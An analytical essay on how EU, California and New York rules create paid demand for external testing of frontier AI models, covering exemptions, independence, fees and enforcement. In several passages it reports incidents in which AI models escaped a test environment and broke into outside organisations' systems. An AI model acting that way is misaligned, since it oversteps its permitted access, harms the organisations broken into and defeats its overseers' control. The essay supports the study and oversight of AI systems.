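# Regulation as a source of paid demand for frontier AI testing

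## How a legal duty becomes a paid order for testing

Frontier AI testing examines the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), deceptive or unreliable behaviour, and safeguards that fail under pressure. The companies that train these models do most of this work themselves. Since 2025, several laws and codes have required or pushed them to bring in outsiders: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and an accord between developers and the White House. Charitable donors have paid for much of the outsiders' work, but the new rules could lead developers to pay for it themselves. How much they would buy, and what, depends on the wording of each rule and on what a company stands to lose by ignoring it.

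A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs while a model learns) and count a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. An evaluator tests models that another company built. Examples are METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models work on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception. An auditor checks whether a company did what a law or its own published rules require. The regulator enforces the rule. For the EU code, the regulator is the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

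### Testing a model and auditing a company

In an external evaluation, people outside the company that built the model give it problems and record what it does, which produces new facts about the model. An audit checks whether the company's conduct complied with a rule. The auditor reads records and interviews staff, and may never test the model. A developer could therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model if it followed its own weak rules, or fail one with a harmless model because it skipped a review it had promised.

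Independent testing and compliance audits both now have a place in law. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the EU code tells its signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, with some exemptions, and Illinois will require large developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance, starting in 2028.

The field's own vocabulary is looser. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weak points) interchangeably. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "external evaluations" and "technical audits" as two names for one activity. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) deliberately propose a single audit that would both verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems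 and practices, with deep access to non-public information.

Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who posts under that name, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different. Under this distinction, METR's tests for dangerous capabilities generate facts, while its review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic analyses evidence. Buck's distinction is more useful for working out who gets paid. Brundage and colleagues list law firms and accounting firms among the possible providers of audits, so if a rule requires only a compliance audit, the money could go to those firms without paying for any new tests of a model.

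### The market before any mandate

Before the new rules, developers decided whether to invite outsiders, whom to invite and on what terms. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whose new institute argues for AI audits, said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts." The developers' own safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, also left them this discretion. Anthropic promises outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible", as Charnock and colleagues note.

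Brundage and colleagues surveyed the resulting arrangements as of December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. A few received early versions of a model, usually through a standard programming interface, but they rarely had more than a few weeks to test it and often had only days. Developers and evaluators negotiated each contract separately and kept it confidential. Some developers mentioned outside testers in their system cards (the reports they publish alongside new models) without naming them. Companies also differ in how much they disclose in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). OpenAI lists the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, while another company confirms that it uses outside testers but prefers not to name them.

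OpenAI has been unusually open about its terms. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish for both confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts call the tester "Supplier" and treat whatever the tester learns from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, which may be direct payment, credits for using its models, or something else. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it; METR, for example, takes no fee.

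Such evaluators relied largely on philanthropy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, calls this support unpredictable and too small, and proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund instead. A paid market existed before the mandates, but it was small, and buyers could stop buying at any time.

What did the buyers want from it? The fullest statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of frontier AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outside assessment three functions:

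- Confirmation: outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or follow the reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe.
- Robustness: outsiders test the same safety claims by methods of their own choosing, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.
- Supplementation: outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff it lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

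OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss is one example of confirmation. The worry was that a malicious user might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI reports that few outsiders have the computing resources to simulate this, so it ran the experiments itself, had third parties criticise the methods, and then changed some of the methods. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, in discussing robustness, gives METR and Apollo Research as examples of evaluators who bring their own methods.

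All three functions help the developer judge its own model, and the Forum recommends them "where appropriate". The Forum's 2025 account explicitly excludes auditing practices and regulatory compliance assessments. A legal requirement is therefore a fourth reason to buy an assessment, outside the scope of that account.

### What a rule needs before it produces a sale

Compliance demand means purchases of outside testing or audits that a developer makes because a rule requires or rewards them. For a duty to produce such a purchase, the rule must cover the developer, and the developer must be unable to satisfy it without an outsider. A qualified seller must exist, the developer must be the one who pays, and breaking the rule must have consequences. If any of these conditions is missing, the duty may still do some good, but it leads to little or no paid testing.

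Whether a rule covers a company depends mostly on thresholds, which become outdated. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules measured the computing power used in pre-training, the long first phase of training, but later training and the computing power a model uses to answer have since become more important. A company can therefore build a very capable model and stay under the threshold. Voluntary codes have a simpler gap, since they don't bind companies that don't sign.

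Drafters can easily leave out the requirement for an outside tester. A developer can meet a duty to assess risk, or to publish a description of how it does so, with its own staff unless the text says otherwise. Even open-ended assessment, which sounds like the most independent item on the Frontier Model Forum's list, can in the Forum's view involve internal staff who are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. A rule read that way creates no work for outside testers such as METR.

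Qualified evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that, at the turn of 2026, the specialised workforce for frontier safety evaluation was probably a few hundred full-time people, including those at government institutes. They put METR at about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, though the organisations may well have grown since. Kahn adds that people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would examine. If a rule excuses a developer who cannot find a qualified evaluator, the developer buys no test; if it does not, scarcity raises the price.

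A developer can comply with a testing duty without placing an order if the regulator accepts testing by a government institute or by a nonprofit funded by donations. One such institute, the UK AI Security Institute, tests frontier models before release and has £66 million a year in public funding. A pooled industry fund would be an intermediate case, since developers would supply the money but the fund would choose the evaluator. Credits for model use are a poor substitute for money because an evaluator cannot pay salaries with them.

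### When a developer buys

Suppose that breach does cost something. A developer weighing an outside test will buy it when the expected penalty it avoids, plus whatever else it gains, exceeds the fee plus the costs of delay and disclosure:

(p₀ − p₁) × L + B > F + D + X

p₀ is the chance of a penalty if the developer does not buy testing, p₁ the chance if it does, and L the size of the penalty. B is the other benefits, F the fee, D the cost of delay, and X the cost of letting outsiders look and perhaps publish what they find.

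If, to use invented figures, the penalty is $1 million and a developer has a 40 percent chance of incurring it without the test and a 5 percent chance with it, buying the test avoids $350,000 in expected penalties. That is more than a fee of $200,000. But a developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day. If waiting two days for the testers costs it a tenth of its revenue for those days, the total cost of testing rises by about $270,000 to about $470,000, and risking the fine is cheaper. Because delay can cost more than the fee, a law's penalties may not make testing worth buying even when they look large next to an evaluator's prices.

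Disclosure is the hardest cost to estimate. Charnock and colleagues discuss it for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like that of staff. Intellectual property may leak. Evaluators may also find that a safeguard the company has praised in public does not work, and a court may demand their notes. A US federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Testing through an ordinary interface exposes much less, so X tends to rise with the depth of the work.

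On the other side of the inequality, B could in principle be large. Brundage and colleagues expect business customers and government purchasers to prefer audited models, and insurers to offer better terms for them. They also think an audit could help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. Investors might want one before a stock market listing. These are mostly predictions about what such parties could demand, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some developers hardly sell to businesses at all. The best evidence for a large B comes from accidents. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A test that prevents one such incident pays for itself many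 times over, but the developer has to believe beforehand that the test would prevent it.

If a buyer sees no such benefit and orders testing only because of the rule, B is zero. Every service the regulator accepts reduces the expected penalty by the same amount, so the left side of the inequality is the same for all of them. The buyer therefore chooses the accepted service with the lowest right side, the sum of fee, delay and disclosure. A more thorough test has a higher fee, takes longer and requires more disclosure, but gives no additional legal protection.

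Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a similar result in a formal model of an AI vendor and a business customer. The vendor chooses how open to inspection its product will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. It is only as open as customers require, because further openness costs money and gives the regulator more evidence to use against it. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance if the vendor also does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. In their numerical example, the best level of harm reduction for society is 0.6, but a vendor chooses 0.23 if its customers cannot easily leave and it faces no independent audit. Easier switching raises that to 0.33, and adding strong independent audits raises it to 0.6.

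The units are arbitrary and the model does not describe the purchase of tests, so it supports the reasoning here only by analogy. It does show that the argument is weakest when the regulator can tell a thin test from a thorough one and punishes the thin one, because p₁ then depends on quality and the cheapest service may no longer be the best buy. Customers who read the reports can have the same effect.

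### Checklist and open-ended testing

The cheapest acceptable service depends on what the rule accepts, and the choice is usually between two styles of testing. In checklist testing, the tester runs a set of tests or checks agreed beforehand, with a defined way to pass. In open-ended testing, the tester looks for unexpected behaviour and may change the questions along the way. Bogen treats these as the ends of a spectrum from "exploratory" to "specific", and most real engagements fall somewhere between.

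OpenAI has used something close to both checklist testing and open-ended exploration on one risk, that a model might help a person make a biological weapon. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the evaluator SecureBio, is a benchmark, a standard set of problems on which anyone with access can score a model. It becomes checklist testing when there is a score that the model must stay below. For its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 models, OpenAI also invited a panel of specialists to work with a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The specialists devised their own scenarios, took them from start to finish, and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice. Their exploration had limits, because OpenAI set the overall question and collected the answers by survey.

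A fixed test is easy to repeat and compare across models, and a regulator can quickly see whether a developer ran it. Bogen considers specific tests like this the most effective at triggering action, such as keeping a product off the market. But they miss whatever their designers left out. A model may know a lot about viruses and still be unable to guide someone through months of laboratory work, or it may do badly on the questions but be good at planning the steps between them. The Frontier Model Forum itself asks whether tests of pathogen knowledge measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Questions can also leak into training data, and once compliance depends on a score, companies have a reason to optimize for the score.

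The specialists can catch some of this because they are free to follow up on surprising answers. But their results depend on who they are and how much time they have. The worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, so finding nothing proves little. Two panels will also try different things, so after a clean report in the second year, a regulator will be unsure whether the model has become safer or the panel was less inventive.

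## The European Union: outside evaluation unless an exemption applies

Of the rules adopted since 2025, the European Union's come closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models, although the law itself does not require them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities. These companies must evaluate the models, test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, mentions "internal or independent external testing". A company that used only its own staff could therefore argue that it had complied with Article 55.

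The detail comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted over nine months and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the duties for models with systemic risk. Two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every general-purpose model. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show compliance with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the safety chapter's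 statement of objectives acknowledges that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the one that covers outside testers. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

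A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice is still bound by Article 55. It has to satisfy the AI Office by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". Nobody yet knows what would count as an adequate alternative to outside testing. Meta could present a thorough internal evaluation and point to the recital. If the AI Office accepts that, refusing to sign also lets a company avoid buying tests.

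Even among signatories there are few possible buyers, because many do not train models near the frontier. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. Updating it would keep the duties on the companies they were written for, but would also limit the market for evaluators.

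### What changed in the drafting

The chairs describe several rounds of drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, and refer to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. One change affects what an evaluator can sell. The third draft, of March 2025, had a separate commitment on outside assessors that covered systemic risk assessments in general, including model evaluations. The final chapter moves the duty to an appendix and limits it to model evaluations. An outsider therefore tests the model, but the developer still decides whether the total risk is acceptable.

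Kaplan's objection has some force, because signatories accept outside testing, which Article 55 does not mention. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration went further, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Supporters of outside testing reply that a company about to launch a product is badly placed to judge its own tests, and that the Act's recital shows legislators had outside testing in mind. They argue that it should be the default, with narrow exceptions. The final Code makes it the default, but its exceptions are not clearly narrow.

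### The duty, step by step

Appendix 3.5 contains the duty, and it works risk by risk. A signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The signatory may identify other risks. For each risk, it runs its own evaluations and, "in addition to" those, must ensure that qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. A separate team inside the company therefore cannot take the outsiders' place, a possibility that the Frontier Model Forum's account of assessment leaves open.

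The duty to use outside evaluators applies to the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. The signatory must repeat the assessment when something undermines its reasons for calling the model safe, and about every six months for its most capable models unless nothing relevant has changed. It need not redo the parts that still hold. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter, often automated tests that don't require outside evaluators.

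Under Measure 3.2, evaluations must "include open-ended testing of the model" to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities, or properties that nobody designed. The text leaves unclear whether outside evaluators must do this part. A developer could plausibly do the open-ended testing itself and hire an outside evaluator only to run a benchmark.

### The similarity exemption

A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluation for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that reached the market before the Code came out, or one that has since completed the full assessment and had its Model Report received by the AI Office. The signatory must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

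The comparison then has three parts. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. There must be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for what it does not know.

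Cheaper and smaller versions of an existing model should qualify for the exemption easily. A new flagship that is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor should not qualify, at least for that risk. The cases in between are doubtful, because the signatory itself chooses the benchmarks and may disregard minor increases in ability that bring no material increase in risk. It could also compare each new model with the one before, so that small gains in capability add up over a series. The safety margin and the ban on known material differences are meant to stop that, but they depend on the signatory's own judgement.

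The requirement is weaker for the oldest reference models, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it. The company's own tests can therefore be enough to exempt a successor that matches it from outside testing. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

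### The search exemption

The other exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any evaluators it identifies. The signatory may then proceed without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable and justify the lack of an evaluator to the AI Office.

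A shortage of evaluators therefore need not raise the price of a test, because the developer may go without outside testing instead. As worded, the exemption also depends on whether the signatory failed to appoint an evaluator, and the Code sets no standard for whether its offer was reasonable. Suppose a developer advertises for the full 20 days but offers two weeks of access and no money, and METR and Apollo Research decline. The AI Office could decide that this did not count as a search, because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose. But the Office would need to see the offer, and the reporting duties do not expressly cover its terms.

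The uncertainty clause could, in principle, make up for this. A company that honestly widened its safety margin because it had no outside test might find that it could no longer call the risk acceptable, which would give it a strong reason to pay more for an evaluator. But the Code has no formula for how much wider the margin should be.

### Qualifications, access and time

An evaluator must meet three requirements to count as adequately qualified:

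- It has significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has suitable information security, both internal and external.
- It has agreed to protect confidential commercial information, if it needs to see any.

The first requirement keeps out the law and accounting firms that might win compliance audits, unless they hire people who test models. The appendix also lists indicative qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a doctorate relevant to the risk or three years of work in a related field. Equivalent experience can count in young fields. This will matter for loss of control, where few people have worked for long.

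The signatory must give evaluators adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide background information, such as the system prompt and past test results, and enough computing power and engineering support to run long tests and fix bugs that make the model look less able than it is. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. Brundage and colleagues found that before the mandates, evaluators often had only days, so a signatory that followed this example would be buying a different and more expensive service.

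The text gives twenty days only as an example, though, and the standard is "adequate." Disputes over the Code are likely to be about what counts as adequate, because a developer with a launch date will think ten days is enough and the evaluator will disagree.

### Whether a fee destroys independence

The evaluators must also be "independent external". The glossary defines this as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must otherwise be free of the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, supported by contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies.

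The better reading of the definition is that an evaluator may accept a fee but may not rely on it. On the strictest reading, any payment creates some financial dependence, so a paid evaluator could never qualify. But the definition mentions contractual safeguards, which makes little sense unless the evaluator and the company may have a contract. Dependence also ordinarily means more than being paid. An evaluator who sells one report to a company and could live without the sale does not depend on it.

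The Code sets no share of revenue above which an evaluator counts as reliant on a developer. An evaluator that earned 60 percent of its income from one developer would surely have trouble calling itself independent, while one that earned 5 percent would have little trouble. Between those figures, independence is a matter of opinion, and evaluators would find it hard to stay out of that range because there are few buyers. An evaluator funded only by developers' fees, with its work spread evenly, would get 20 percent of its income from each of 5 developers, or about 7 percent from each of 15. If the AI Office set a cap of, say, 15 percent, such an evaluator would need at least seven paying developers, so grants or government contracts would probably have to supply part of its income.

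The glossary does not define "associates". In accounting, an associate is a company in which another has a significant stake but not control. If the same meaning applies here, fees from one developer could compromise an evaluator's independence when it tests the model of another developer that holds such a stake in the first.

OpenAI's standard terms raise a separate problem because they let the company review and approve what outside assessors publish. Approving a publication is different from controlling its conclusion, so the terms might be compatible with the definition. But an evaluator that expects OpenAI to cut its strongest paragraph might write the report differently.

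### Who pays

The Code does not expressly require the developer to pay the evaluator. It lists access, information, time, computing power and engineering support among the things a signatory provides. A signatory may rely on the evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff, and the Code does not specify who pays them. A government institute or a donor-funded nonprofit could do the whole evaluation without charging the developer, provided it qualifies as independent.

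So developers have a fairly strong duty to arrange a test but only a weak duty to buy one. Payment becomes likely only when free evaluators run out, which may happen fairly soon because there are so few. Even then, a developer can use the search exemption instead of paying.

After release, the Code explicitly addresses payment by evaluators rather than payment to them. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The similarity exemption applies here too. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and, in all but exceptional cases, can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business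 days.

Measure 3.5 saves an academic group the cost of access and gives it legal protection, but the group still needs a grant to pay its staff. The measure therefore creates external evaluation without compliance demand. It may even slightly reduce paid work, if developers come to leave exploratory research to the free evaluators and pay only for a short list of tests before launch.

### What the AI Office learns, and what the public learns

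A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A signatory acting in good faith may delay the full report by up to 15 business days, but it must provide an interim version without delay. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the access and resources that the outside evaluators received. The signatory can also have the evaluators give this information to the AI Office directly, which is probably better, since an evaluator has less reason than the signatory to describe a short testing period, such as three days, as adequate.

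Under Measure 7.4, the signatory includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The signatory must also explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, show which exemption applied and why. Another measure requires it to explain whether and how the outside findings influenced its decision to release the model. These requirements make skipping the test harder than a duty to test alone would, because the signatory has to report the omission in writing to the body that can fine it.

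The public sees much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and can omit who the evaluators were, how long they had and what they were paid. Readers still rely on what each company volunteers, which ranges from OpenAI's list of names to confirmation only that outsiders took part. The AI Office may know by now which signatories have claimed an exemption, but an evaluator trying to estimate demand cannot find out.

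### An illustration in team-days

How much work could the duty create? Suppose a developer releases four new models in a year, each of which raises only the four specified risks, and an outside team spends 20 business days on each combination:

4 models × 4 risks × 20 business days = 320 team-days

The developer would keep about 1.4 teams busy full time if each team works about 230 days a year. The four risks and the 20 days come from the Code, and the other inputs are invented. The exemptions quickly shrink the total.

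| Case | Model-risk pairs | Team-days | Full-time teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 16 | 320 | 1.4 |
| Two of the four models are similarly safe or safer on every risk | 8 | 160 | 0.7 |
| The other two models are also similarly safe on manipulation | 6 | 120 | 0.5 |
| The search for a loss-of-control evaluator also fails | 4 | 80 | 0.3 |
| Every search fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case in the fourth row is plausible. Two of the four models are smaller versions of existing ones, the flagships are no more manipulative than their predecessors, and no qualified evaluator is available to study loss of control. None of these claims is outrageous, but together they exempt the developer from three quarters of the outside evaluation work.

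Other factors could raise the estimate. A signatory may identify further risks beyond the four, a flagship model may need another assessment after six months, and 20 days is the low end of what the appendix describes as appropriate. The estimate would be lower if one team covered two related risks in the same month with the same access. Even before the exemptions, I think the 320 could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

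Without exemptions, the 5 to 15 companies that the chairs had in mind would need between 1,600 and 4,800 team-days of testing, or roughly 7 to 21 full-time teams. At five people per team, that is about 35 to 105 people, a large share of the few hundred specialists that Brundage and colleagues estimated. If a team charged €10,000 a day (also an invented figure), each developer would pay €3.2 million a year and the whole market would be worth €16 million to €48 million. With the exemptions in the fourth row, it would be worth a quarter of that. These sums would change an evaluator's finances but are small for a frontier developer, so the fee is unlikely to determine whether a developer buys testing.

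### Fines and the cost of waiting

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is enough by itself for a fine.

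For a larger company, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, so it can be compared with the cost of delay without knowing the company's size. Under the invented odds used earlier, a 40 percent chance of a penalty without the test and 5 percent with it, buying the test avoids an expected loss of 3.8 days of revenue at the maximum fine. If the test delays a launch by the full 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, and each day of delay costs a tenth of a day's revenue, the delay costs 2.8 days of revenue and the test is worth buying. If the likely fine is only half the maximum, the test avoids a loss of 1.9 days and the company does better without it. The break-even fine is about 2.2 percent of turnover, and a first offender that had signed the Code might reasonably expect a smaller one.

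This is too pessimistic for two reasons. A developer can run outside tests alongside its own and lose far fewer than 28 days, especially if it looks for an evaluator while the model is still in training. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which could cost a company far more than the fine. That threat would have to be credible, though, and the Commission has never restricted a frontier model.

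### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for enforcement, which include a framework for its own evaluations of models, according to the law firm Sorainen. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts for these evaluations, so the EU itself could become a customer of the same few evaluators. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions under Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some companies received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

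Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the quotation from Euronews, adds that the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

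The Commission later asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their risk assessment in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. None of the coverage reports a fine so far. The EU's wider effort to delay parts of the AI Act has not changed these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, concerns high-risk AI systems and does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

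The AI Office's ability to tell a thorough outside evaluation from a superficial one depends partly on its staff. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs of the Code had wanted 100 in the safety unit. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

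A legal dispute could also make the first big case a poor test of Appendix 3.5. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test environment. The Code has signatories manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, but it makes the full assessment, with its outside evaluation, mandatory at least before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agent escaped during internal testing. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own use could argue that it did not yet owe anyone an outside test.

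## California and New York: disclosing outside testing without having to buy it

California and New York regulate many of the same companies as the EU Code but require much less of them on outside testing. A large frontier developer must tell the public how much it uses outside testers, but it may lawfully use none. Earlier versions of both states' bills also required a yearly outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing them.

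The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. New York followed on 19 December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with agreed amendments. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments bring RAISE closer to California's law. Either law covers few potential buyers of testing. In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), MultiState expected RAISE to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and almost no other companies.

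### What a developer must publish

SB 53 requires two documents. The first is a published safety framework, called a frontier AI framework. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The framework must cover ten topics, including the use of third parties to assess these risks and the safeguards against them.

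Developers publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report. A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports, and need not mention evaluators.

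New York's amended act requires the same two things, but the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. California's bill also required specific detail until legislators cut the phrase. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that a company might be tied to a published technique after discovering a better one. The extra detail probably does little to encourage outside testing, since a company that uses no outside evaluators has no such testing to describe.

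Two of SB 53's definitions help evaluators. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the initial training, so a company cannot avoid the law by shifting computing power to those later stages. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so OpenAI, for example, can send an unreleased model to METR without first publishing a report.

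### Why "none" is a lawful answer

SB 53 sets no minimum for using third parties, so a developer can use none, although the requirement to describe how it "approaches" using them could be read as assuming that every developer uses some. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, also indicates that using third parties is optional. It explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and it describes the third-party item as a disclosure of "whether third parties are involved". A developer that uses none must still say so to comply.

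A company that does use outside testers can comply with SB 53 with very little testing or disclosure. The law defines neither "third party" nor "evaluator", so a paid consultant who spent an afternoon with the model would seem to count. The report does not have to name the consultant or say how long the testing took. The EU Code, by contrast, has a test of independence, lists qualifications and gives 20 business days as an example of testing time.

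The July 2025 version of the bill would have required much more. A developer would have had to publish the results of any assessment by a contracted third party and disclose how much access the third party had before release and for how long, whether it was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on its work or on what it could reveal. Readers could then have told a three-day engagement from a two-month one, which would have given developers some reason to pay for the longer one. The final law replaced all this with the one line about extent.

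The public disclosure also covers only models the company releases. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and SB 53 does not require them to mention outside evaluators. OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face, so the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose publicly whether any outsider had examined them.

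### What pressure remains

If a framework promises no outside test, there is no penalty for skipping one. In the earlier inequality, p₀ then equals p₁, so the expected saving is zero and whether the developer buys a test depends entirely on B, the benefits other than avoiding a fine.

A developer can, however, make itself liable for skipping outside testing. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company whose framework promised outside evaluation of every new model would violate the law by skipping one, whereas before SB 53 it would mostly have risked embarrassment.

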